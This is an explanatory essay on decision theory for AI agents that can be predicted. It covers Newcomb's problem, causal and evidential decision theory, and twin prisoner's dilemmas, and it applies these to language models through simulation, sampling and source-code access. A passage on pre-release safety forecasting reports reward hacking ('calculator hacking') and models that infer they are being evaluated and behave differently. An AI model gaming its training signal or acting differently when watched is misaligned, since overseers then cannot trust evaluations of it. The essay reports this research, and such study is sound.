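# Decision theories for AI agents that can be predicted

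## Newcomb's problem and the ways an AI agent can be predicted

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the closed box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*), and it keeps whatever is in the boxes it takes. Before the agent chooses, a Predictor forecasts the choice, putting $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects one-boxing and leaving that box empty if it expects two-boxing. The Predictor is usually right, and the agent knows this. When the agent chooses, nothing it does can change what the closed box contains.

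The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Both principles seem sensible, but they lead to opposite choices about the two boxes.

### Dominance against expected utility

A utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does the act:

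EU(A) = Σ P_A(x) · u(x)

Here x runs over the outcomes, u(x) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(x) is its probability given act A. In *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, the blogger morallawwithin illustrates this with a walk and a 20% chance of rain. A dry walk is worth 10 without an umbrella and 8 with one, while a wet walk is worth −5 without an umbrella and 2 with one. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the walker should slightly prefer to leave it.

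Dominance needs no probabilities. If one act turns out better than another in every state the world might be in, the agent should not choose the other. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem are these:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the Predictor did, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone, so two-boxing dominates.

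*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) calculates the expected payoffs when the Predictor is right 90% of the time, treating dollars as utilities. Given that the agent one-boxes, there is a 90% chance that the million is there, so the expected payoff is $900,000. Given that it two-boxes, the chance is 10%, and the expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. By this calculation, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the Predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, assuming these amounts and equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers.

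Each principle has ordinary cases in which it is right and the other goes wrong. Suppose a smoker argues that either she will get cancer or she won't, and that in both cases she would rather have had the pleasure of smoking. Her dominance reasoning is bad because smoking changes the odds of cancer, and dominance is safe only when the states do not depend on the act. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of Nozick's in which dominance gives the right answer. Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but men who become athletes are less likely to be that man's sons, and so less likely to fall ill. It would be silly for Joe to pick athletics for this reason, because his career cannot alter who his father was.

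The dispute is about what "depend" means. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on the choice only in the sense that the choice is good evidence of them, since it does not cause them. Nozick thought that influence was crucial. A one-boxer can agree that the choice has no influence on the contents and still point out that one-boxers tend to leave with more money.

Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 people who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favoured two boxes more strongly, by 73% to 21% according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, though there were only 48 of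 them.

### Why software makes the case less far-fetched

A common objection to Newcomb's problem is that nobody will ever face it. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 volume of essays, calls the familiar version "fantastical" but allows that realistic variants may arise in elections or monetary policy. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees in part. He argues that a Predictor of modest accuracy could be built today from statistical patterns in people's histories and examination results. A nearly perfect one would have to simulate the thoughts of the person choosing, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any.

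That obstacle applies to human choosers. Neal's standard problem admits only human beings, and he treats AI participants as a separate case. A program on a digital computer can be simulated by running it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory, inspect its source code, or watch what it does in an artificial environment. None of this requires mysterious powers, and a model's developer can do most of it routinely.

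An *agent* is any system that takes in information and selects among options. For a language model, this includes the model, its instructions and the software that runs it. An *act* is the option the agent takes on one occasion, such as taking only the closed box. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's act after each possible observation, including observations it never makes. An example is "take only the closed box if I can't see inside it, and take both boxes if I can". A *Predictor* is anyone or anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast, such as a person, a company or another program. A *twin* is a copy of the agent, or another agent that reasons in nearly the same way.

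A *Newcomb-like problem* is any decision in which the choice is correlated with something good or bad that it does not cause. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* gives two ways this can happen: the agent is predicted, or it deals with someone very similar to itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes both to a part of the environment that behaves like the agent, which may be another agent or a sufficiently good model of the first.

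### Four routes to a prediction

The simplest way to predict an AI agent is to look at what a copy of it chooses, which requires no forecasting. Two copies of a model that receive the same input go through the same computation, so either one's choice reveals the other's. Suppose two airlines each ask the same model, in the same words, whether to undercut the other on a shared route. Each would profit by undercutting alone, but both lose if both do it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The test questions for language models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) include the pure form of this dilemma, in which two exact copies play and the second does not see the first one's move.

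With suitable payoffs, a prisoner's dilemma between twins matches Newcomb's problem exactly. In morallawwithin's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above, with a twin in place of the Predictor.

Most twins won't be exact copies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* roughly measures how alike two models are by how often they give the same answers to a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Two random policies agree on about 34.1% of these questions, so a match rate has to be compared with that baseline. Even a high match rate is only evidence that two models will agree on the next question, since they can agree on a whole questionnaire and still differ on the case that matters.

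Another way to predict an agent is to read its code. If a purchasing program contains a line that accepts any offer under $500, a seller who has seen the line will ask for $499. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) models this advantage formally. A human player may read and copy the AI's source code but not alter it, and so takes the AI's strategy as given and picks the best reply. A large language model is much harder to read. The program that runs it is short and reveals little about its behavior. The behavior comes from the weights, which are billions of numbers, and people usually can't look up in them what the model will choose.

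The third route is to run the agent's weights, which a Predictor can do if it holds them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and so learn what it will do in the actual game. A Predictor will not run the simulation if the forecast is worth less than the computing time.

OpenAI has tried something like this on a large scale to forecast safety problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, then compared these forecasts with the actual rates after release. Across 60 pairs of a behavior and a model release, the forecast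 and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The forecast rate of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (roughly, gaming the training signal instead of doing the task), was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A simulated run is a good guide to what the model does with the same input, but it is less reliable if the real input differs or if the model can tell that it is in a simulation. Williams and colleagues note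 that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. If the simulation is good enough, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is in the simulation or the real setting, an uncertainty that *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* also describes.

The last way to predict an agent is from its record. A customer-service model that has granted a refund to every customer who threatened a bad review will probably grant the next one, and customers can learn this without seeing its code. Forecasts based on a record can be hard to improve on. Williams and colleagues compared their simulations with a naive forecast that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. Simulation gave the better forecast for only 11 of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4, and it was no better on average by the measure they had fixed beforehand. Its advantage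 was in behaviors whose rates had changed by half or more, where it came closer in 8 of 11 cases. The naive forecast did this well even though it used a predecessor's record rather than the model's own. But a record is least reliable when someone has retrained the agent, or when the agent meets a situation unlike any it has met before.

### What sampling does to a forecast

Random sampling complicates all four routes. At each step, a language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler draws one at random. The probability of drawing a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the *temperature*. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. At higher temperatures the other tokens become more likely, so two identical copies with identical input can choose differently.

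Suppose a model one-boxes in 90% of runs at its usual sampling temperature. A Predictor who knows this, but knows nothing about the particular draw, does best by always forecasting one-boxing and will be right 90% of the time. Two copies sampled separately will agree in only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. For a model that splits evenly between the two choices, both figures drop to 50%. These figures depend on how often the model makes each final choice, so a model can word its reasoning differently in every run and still be predictable if it nearly always reaches the same answer.

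However, the 90% figure overstates how well the Predictor anticipates the agent's choice. In the one run out of ten in which the sampler lands on two boxes, the million is still there, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000. The Predictor based its forecast on the model's odds, not on the draw. Neal's conditions exclude this case because they require the Predictor to be equally accurate about those who take one box and those who take two, whereas this Predictor is always right about one-boxers and always wrong about two-boxers. Under Nozick's cruder safeguard, the Predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise deliberately.

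If a policy can include probabilities, sampling can therefore remove the link between a forecast and a single act without removing the link between the forecast and the policy. Retraining the model to one-box in 99% of runs, or in 1%, changes what a competent Predictor will do, but the result of a particular draw does not. If the Predictor also has the random seed, the number from which the sampler generates its draws, and can replay the run exactly, its forecast is again linked to the act itself.

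### Four theories of how to choose

Four theories of how an agent in this position should choose matter most here. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed or predicted, including in a twin or a Predictor's simulation. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it follows the policy that looks best from its prior, the beliefs it held before any observation.

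## Describing a decision problem that contains a predictor

What the four theories recommend can depend on details that a short description of a problem leaves out. A full description takes six steps:

1. List the agent's options, including choosing at random if the agent can do that.
2. List everything that matters to the outcome and is correlated with the choice.
3. For each item on that list, say whether it is an effect of the choice, shares a cause with the choice, or comes from the same computation.
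4. State what the agent knows when it chooses.
5. Say whether the Predictor forecasts a single act or a whole policy.
6. Give the Predictor's accuracy separately for each act.

The items correlated with the choice should be facts like "the Predictor expected one-boxing", not "the Predictor is correct". Schmidtz and Wright consider a table for Newcomb's problem whose columns are whether the Predictor is correct or mistaken. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the Predictor is correct and nothing if it is mistaken, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is correct and $1,001,000 if it is mistaken. Neither choice dominates in this table, but only because the columns depend on the choice. The prediction has already been made when the agent acts, but the agent's choice determines whether it is correct.

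Some effects of a choice are easy to overlook because they come later. Neal rules these out by having each person play once and care only about the money from that game. An AI agent that meets the same Predictor every day faces a different problem, because each choice goes into the agent's record and so helps cause the next day's forecast.

### Causal graphs for three problems

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines the arrows exactly, using an equation for how each variable gets its value. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the equation for the second.

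His running example is the smoking lesion. A gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself does no harm. The person choosing enjoys smoking but would much rather avoid cancer. Let G be the gene, A smoking, Y cancer and U utility, and let each ε stand for everything else that affects a variable:

G := f_G(ε_G), A := f_A(G, ε_A), Y := f_Y(G, ε_Y), U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)

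So arrows run from the gene to smoking and to cancer, and from both of those to utility. No arrow joins smoking and cancer.

The equations let us separate what smoking indicates from what it does. To find what it indicates, we leave the equations alone and look at the people who smoke. To find what it does, we delete the equation for A, set A by hand, and see what changes. Suppose that 20% of people have the gene. Of these, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer, while of everyone else 20% smoke and 1% get cancer. Half of all smokers then have the gene, and 25.5% of smokers get cancer, compared with about 3.9% of non-smokers. But if a government forced everyone to smoke, or forced everyone to stop, 10.8% would get cancer in either case. Roughly, EDT compares the rates for smokers and non-smokers, while CDT compares the rates under the two government policies.

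In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the choice and the prediction to the payoff. There is no arrow between the choice and the prediction, because the prediction comes first and the agent doesn't see it. Some earlier cause of both must therefore explain why they match. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) first draws this cause as a predisposition with an arrow to each. It then replaces the predisposition with a node for the agent's decision rule, which fixes how the agent chooses and also affects how the Predictor forecasts. The resulting graph is much like that of the smoking lesion problem, but with the agent's decision rule in place of the gene. Much of the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

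In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players run the same source code. Each gets +1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets +2 and the cooperator gets −1. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs of this game, and the right one depends on what one imagines changing. If someone alters the compiled program on one machine, the twin's program stays the same. The shared code is then a common cause, with an arrow to each player's policy, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the twin does. If the code itself gives a different answer wherever it runs, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's, and the only possible outcomes are +1 for both or 0 for both.

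MacDermott and colleagues call the second graph "logical-causal", and they acknowledge that no one yet knows how to establish such a graph by experiment. Because the two graphs differ, a description should record "comes from the same computation" separately from "shares a cause".

### What the agent knows and what the Predictor forecasts

A choice can be evidence only about something the agent doesn't already know. Suppose the gene causes smoking by causing a craving, and the smoker notices that she has the craving. She can infer that she probably has the gene, and lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence. Neal points out that the gene might instead make people favor a decision rule that leads them to smoke. Everyone could then have the same craving, and the choice would be the first sign of the gene. The description "a gene causes smoking and cancer" is consistent with both mechanisms.

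Neal finds a similar gap in a game-show story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle with a 99% success rate asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. Her classmates had just jeered at someone who took one box, so she could have worked out that philosophy students take two and that the oracle had left her closed box empty. Neal therefore requires that nothing the agent knows should change its estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct, given either choice.

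The agent must also believe the description of the problem. In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson argue that if an agent doesn't think the boxes' contents depend on a prediction of its choice, its only rational option is to take both boxes.

When agents choose at random, the Predictor may be forecasting only their policy, as with the sampled model earlier, even if it is equally accurate for both acts. In Neal's example, half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A Predictor that can tell the two groups apart and forecasts the more likely act for each is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. These figures match a standard Newcomb's problem with 80% accuracy, but here a participant who has settled on a probability of 0.8 can infer that the million is there, whichever act the draw selects.

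MacDermott and colleagues recommend always letting the prediction depend on the decision rule. Otherwise, an agent that sees the prediction before choosing could do the opposite, and no accurate Predictor could exist.

### Accuracy has to be given for each act

The most common error in describing these problems is to give a single figure for the Predictor's accuracy. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people one-box, and that a Predictor always predicts one-boxing. It is 99% accurate, but its prediction doesn't depend on the individual. It is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so the opaque box always contains the million.

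The table compares it with two Predictors that have some skill, for the same population. The payoffs are averages for people who make each choice.

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall | One-boxers get | Two-boxers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "one box" | 100% | 0% | 99% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Moderate skill | 70% | 70% | 70% | $700,000 | $301,000 |
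| High skill | 99% | 99% | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Someone who hears only "99% accurate" will probably use the bottom row, even though the top row may be correct. The 70% Predictor is less accurate overall than the one that always says "one box", but its forecasts contain far more information about the person choosing.

If a₁ is the accuracy for one-boxers and a₂ the accuracy for two-boxers, one-boxers get more on average when

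a₁ + a₂ − 1 > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

The left side is the probability that a one-boxer gets the million minus the probability that a two-boxer does. It is zero for the Predictor that always predicts "one box". The formula gives the earlier 50.05% threshold when the two accuracies are equal.

Real people do reason from the overall figure. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose first thought was that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a Predictor could say "two boxes" every time and be right about 90% of the time. The psychologists Shafir and Tversky avoided this error in a 1992 experiment that Neal describes. They told 40 participants that a computer program had filled the closed box for 92% of those who took it alone and for 17% of those who took both. The open box held 20 points and the closed box might hold 250, so the gap of 75 percentage points was far larger than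 needed for people who took one box to score more on average. Of the participants, 65% took one box. The program didn't exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do for a million.

A Predictor can make its accuracy for one-boxers equal to its accuracy for two-boxers by adding randomness. Neal imagines a population in which 80% of people belong to a group where 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group where 55% one-box. A Predictor that always forecasts the group's majority choice is correct for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a random 13.9% of the larger group, it is correct for 77% of each.

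### When to take one box and when to take two

That calculation is part of the model in Neal's August 2026 paper, whose main claim is that the right choice depends on how the Predictor works. In the version he thinks people could build today, the Predictor sorts participants into categories, such as people born in North America who are under 180 cm tall and have never taken a philosophy course. It then predicts each participant's choice from how often earlier people in the same category took one box. It would have to lie to those earlier people about its accuracy to collect honest data. Nobody has run such a scheme, and Neal says his argument only requires that we can imagine one.

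A participant who doesn't know her own category has no reason to doubt that the Predictor's overall accuracy applies to her. If she does know it, the accuracy she should expect can differ. In one of Neal's examples, the Predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the population is split into two categories of 80% and 20%. A participant with no idea how either group tends to choose should estimate the Predictor's accuracy for her at about 72% if she is in the large category and 63% if she is in the small one. Both figures are far above 50.05%, so the two ways of calculating still conflict.

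Neal argues that she should take both boxes. He starts from the smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, and moves towards Newcomb's problem through an "impersonal" version. Here the Predictor makes the same forecast for every adult in Toronto, according to what most of them do. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians one-box, but not which. A typical Torontonian who starts out undecided between the two, and then finds herself taking one box, should conclude that one-boxers are probably the majority:

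(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So if she takes one box, she should be 80% confident that the million is there, and if she takes both, 80% confident that it isn't. Yet everyone in Toronto gets the same forecast, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal thinks ordinary Newcomb's problems are like this, except that the common causes are more numerous and harder to picture. He argues that if two-boxing would be right whatever those causes turned out to be, it is right even when one doesn't know them.

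The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this last step. The agent's choice is evidence of what is in the box only until the agent learns the cause, so in his view these are different problems that can have different answers. Neal replies that someone who reasons this way would pay to find out whether she had the gene and then smoke either way, which he finds clearly irrational. Neal's starting point is also less secure than it looks. The agreement about smoking is firmest when the gene works through a craving, and a one-boxer can accept smoking in that case because the craving is already evidence of the gene and smoking adds none.

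Neal reaches the opposite answer for a Predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts in detail. The participant then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the Predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, the expected gain from one-boxing is

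0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The causal graph now has an arrow from the choice to the contents of the box, so even CDT recommends one-boxing. By the same arithmetic, a chance of about 0.1% of being the simulation would be enough for CDT to recommend it.

This answer assumes, first, that a simulated person is conscious and can't tell that she is simulated and, second, that she cares how much money the real person gets. Neal says that the usual disagreement returns if she doesn't care. He leaves open whether his answer applies to AI participants. An AI agent that works for a client might easily satisfy the second assumption, since the simulated copy and the real one would both want the client to have the money. The first assumption might fail if something in the agent's input, such as a live connection to a bank, showed that it was the real one.

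### Is the standard problem underspecified?

Neal's two answers might suggest that the usual story doesn't contain enough information to have an answer. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a version of this objection in 1975, pointing out that "highly accurate" could describe the Predictor's overall record, which doesn't specify its accuracy for each act. Neal replies that one can stipulate equal accuracy for both acts, and that this is the natural way to describe a skilled Predictor.

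*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), by David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, sets out the clash between expected utility and dominance. According to Neal, they object that the story fits two different problems. In one, the prediction matches the choice with a fixed probability, and in the other, the prediction and the choice are statistically independent. Neal replies that the independent version discards the Predictor's skill, without which there is no puzzle, and that the argument for taking both boxes doesn't require independence.

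These replies settle how accurate the predictor is, but not why it is accurate. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* describes two people who explain the same track record differently. The two-boxer attributes it to a very good psychologist, while the one-boxer sees a link between the choice and the outcome, perhaps because the Predictor has simulated the agent's algorithm. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) also makes the answer depend on the mechanism, favoring one box if the agent believes that the Predictor has enough data to be almost omniscient.

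Sjölander shows how this could be measured. He complains that decision theorists often say one theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposes comparing the average payoffs that would result if a policy-maker imposed each theory on everyone. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much the imposed theory changes the Predictor's forecast. Let Δ be the probability that the Predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows a two-boxing theory, minus that probability if everyone follows a one-boxing theory. The two-boxing theory does better if Δ is less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one, and worse if Δ is greater.

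A developer who trains an AI agent is in a similar position to this policy-maker. If the Predictor runs the agent's weights, retraining the agent to one-box will change the forecast, and Δ will be close to 1. If the Predictor relies only on the behavior of the company's earlier models, retraining this agent won't change the forecast, and Δ will be zero. Both Predictors could have the same record of accuracy for each act. Two-boxers can accept all of this, because Sjölander's test compares theories that someone imposes before the prediction, while their argument is about an agent that chooses after it.

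## Choosing by causal effect or by evidence

CDT and EDT both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is a weighted average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes. They use different weights because they define "the probability of an outcome if the agent does the act" differently.

### The two formulas

EDT uses an ordinary conditional probability:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

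The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory around this formula in 1965. V(A) measures how good it would be to learn that one will do A. V(A) is undefined if the agent is certain it won't do A, because P(O | A) is then undefined.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from what would happen if the agent performed each act. Their formula replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional statement:

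U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O)

Here A □→ O means "if the agent were to do A, O would happen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes V as a measure of how auspicious an act is and U as a measure of how well the act achieves the agent's goals.

The verdict depends on how one reads the conditional. "If I took only the closed box, the Predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there" is good English, and on that reading the formula favors taking one box. Causal decision theorists rule out this reading by holding fixed everything the act doesn't influence, including yesterday's forecast. Brian Skyrms, one of the theory's founders, stipulated this. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that everyday conditionals don't always hold those things fixed.

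The formula also assumes that there is a fact about what would happen. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, both "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are false. Each gets probability zero, and the formula values this terrible bet at zero. David Lewis's 1981 version avoids the problem:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

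Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. One such hypothesis is that taking the bet gives an even chance of each loss, so the bet's value under it is −$99.50, which is correct. The weights P(K) are the same for every act, so an act is not rated higher for being evidence of a favorable K.

Gallow shows that, under some assumptions about how outcomes are described, the two causal formulas agree if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, who quotes this remark in *Letters from Long Ago*, once thought it played down their differences too much. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of causal decision theory that is easier to program, in which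 the act is set by hand in a causal graph, as described earlier.

### Newcomb's problem and the twins

In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses: the closed box is full, or it is empty. Let q be the agent's probability that the box is full, and let a be the Predictor's accuracy, which is the same for both acts.

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
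| EDT | 1,000,000a | 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000 |

EDT recommends one box when a is above 0.5005. CDT recommends both, by a margin of $1,000, whatever q is. A CDT agent that knows how it reasons, and knows that the Predictor does too, may be nearly certain that the box is empty, but it still takes both. Causal decision theorists accept this. Wolfgang Schwarz, for example, writes that two-boxing is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, while granting that most people who do it leave with only $1,000. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is rational.

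According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT can still recommend developing a disposition to one-box before the prediction. For the same reason, a developer who follows CDT might train an agent to one-box.

The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way. In the version given earlier, each twin gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Let m be the chance that the twins' choices match, whichever choice the agent makes. For EDT, cooperating is worth m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1 and defecting is worth 2(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m is above 3/4. For CDT, let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2q, so defecting is always better by 1.

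The threshold of 3/4 belongs to these payoffs. In general, m must exceed

(T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

where T is the lone defector's payoff, S the lone cooperator's, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. In the million-dollar version, the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005 again. Two EDT agents that expect to match 70% of the time would defect in the small game and cooperate in the large one.

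A measured match rate can be the wrong number to use for m. Suppose the twins are separate samples from a model that cooperates in 90% of runs, and each twin knows this. They match in 82% of games, which is above 3/4. But whatever one twin chooses, the other still cooperates with probability 0.9. Under EDT, cooperating is then worth 0.8 and defecting 1.8, so EDT recommends defecting. One twin's choice is evidence about the other's only if it reveals something about the model that the twin didn't already know.

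### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The oldest objection to EDT is that it recommends the wrong act in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares assign a value of $1,000 to smoking and $1,000,000 to surviving. If we use the cancer rates given earlier and treat every case as fatal, the expected value under EDT is $746,000 for smoking and about $961,000 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT uses the same cancer rate for both acts. For someone who starts from the rate in the whole population, the expected value under CDT is $893,000 for smoking and $892,000 for abstaining, so it recommends smoking.

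By abstaining, the smoker gives up a pleasure and does nothing for her health. Lewis called this sort of choice "managing the news". A one-boxer can't just dismiss the example, because Gibbard and Harper showed that it has the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem with the names changed. They argued that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain.

The philosopher Ellery Eells gave EDT a way out, the *tickle defence*. The gene presumably works through a desire, like the craving discussed earlier, and once the smoker has felt it (the "tickle"), her choice tells her nothing more about her genes:

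P(gene | craving, smokes) = P(gene | craving, abstains)

Let r be the probability of cancer for someone with her craving. EDT then values smoking at 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000 and abstaining at 1,000,000(1 − r), so it recommends smoking. Arif Ahmed's objection to Neal, described earlier, relies on the same idea.

The defence can also remove EDT's reason to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eells's version of EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the Predictor works from desires that the agent can observe in itself, the agent learns nothing new about the forecast from its own choice. EDT then recommends one-boxing only if the Predictor knows something about the coming choice that the agent doesn't, for instance because it has simulated the agent's reasoning to the end.

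The defence also requires self-knowledge. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of the lesion problem, the lesion changes the agent's preferences, and she can't see which preferences she has. Eells objected that this is contrived, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that troubles the EDT agent would not exist. They recommend abandoning the example.

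Hidden preferences are less contrived for software, because a language model can't look up its dispositions in its weights and its account of its own motives may be wrong. Suppose a faulty batch of training data makes some coding models favor a certain software library and also leave security holes elsewhere in their code. If a model is told about this correlation, but not whether it trained on the faulty batch, its choice of that library would be evidence that its code has security holes. Under EDT, the model could then choose a worse library, even though this would not fix any of the holes.

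Developers could supply the missing self-knowledge by telling the model which data it trained on, or how often it picked the library in a thousand test runs. Its choice on one occasion would then add little or no evidence, and EDT would recommend the better library. But the same kind of record stops sampled twins from cooperating, as with the model known to cooperate in 90% of runs. Whether more self-knowledge improves an EDT agent's results therefore depends on which problems it will face.

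### XOR blackmail

EDT has a costlier case, which self-knowledge doesn't fix. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A Predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts how she would respond to a certain letter. The letter demands $1,000 and says that the Predictor has sent it only because exactly one of these is true:

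- there are no termites, and she will pay;
- there are termites, and she won't pay.

When the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, assuming the Predictor never errs. If she pays, there are no termites, so EDT values paying at −$1,000. If she refuses, there are termites, so EDT values refusing at −$1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing because it treats the probability p of termites as the same for both acts, which makes paying worth −$1,000,000p − $1,000 and refusing worth −$1,000,000p.

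Being willing to pay affects when a letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. Someone who would pay receives a letter if her house is sound, and someone who would refuse receives one if it is infested. Suppose the chance of termites is 0.4%. The person who would pay has a 99.6% chance of getting a letter and losing $1,000, and she has the same risk of termites as everyone else. Her expected loss is $4,996, against $4,000 for the person who would refuse.

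The 0.4% comes from an earlier version of the story in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). There the victim is an AI that trades shares, the bad news is a possible scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer is a researcher who has read its source code. If the AI follows EDT, the researcher can collect the blackmail money whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always.

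The tickle defence doesn't help here, because the correlation comes from how the blackmailer decides when to send a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent that knows all its own motives, and even knows that it is going to pay, will still pay. It would refuse if it were already certain that it would refuse, because EDT can't assign a value to an action the agent is certain it won't take, but someone else would have to work out the right answer and instil that certainty. A defender of EDT can correctly say that, among people who have received a letter, those who pay have sound houses, but the blackmailer created that pattern by choosing when to send letters. Before any letter came, EDT would have advised the agent to commit to refusing.

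### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the corresponding case against CDT. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

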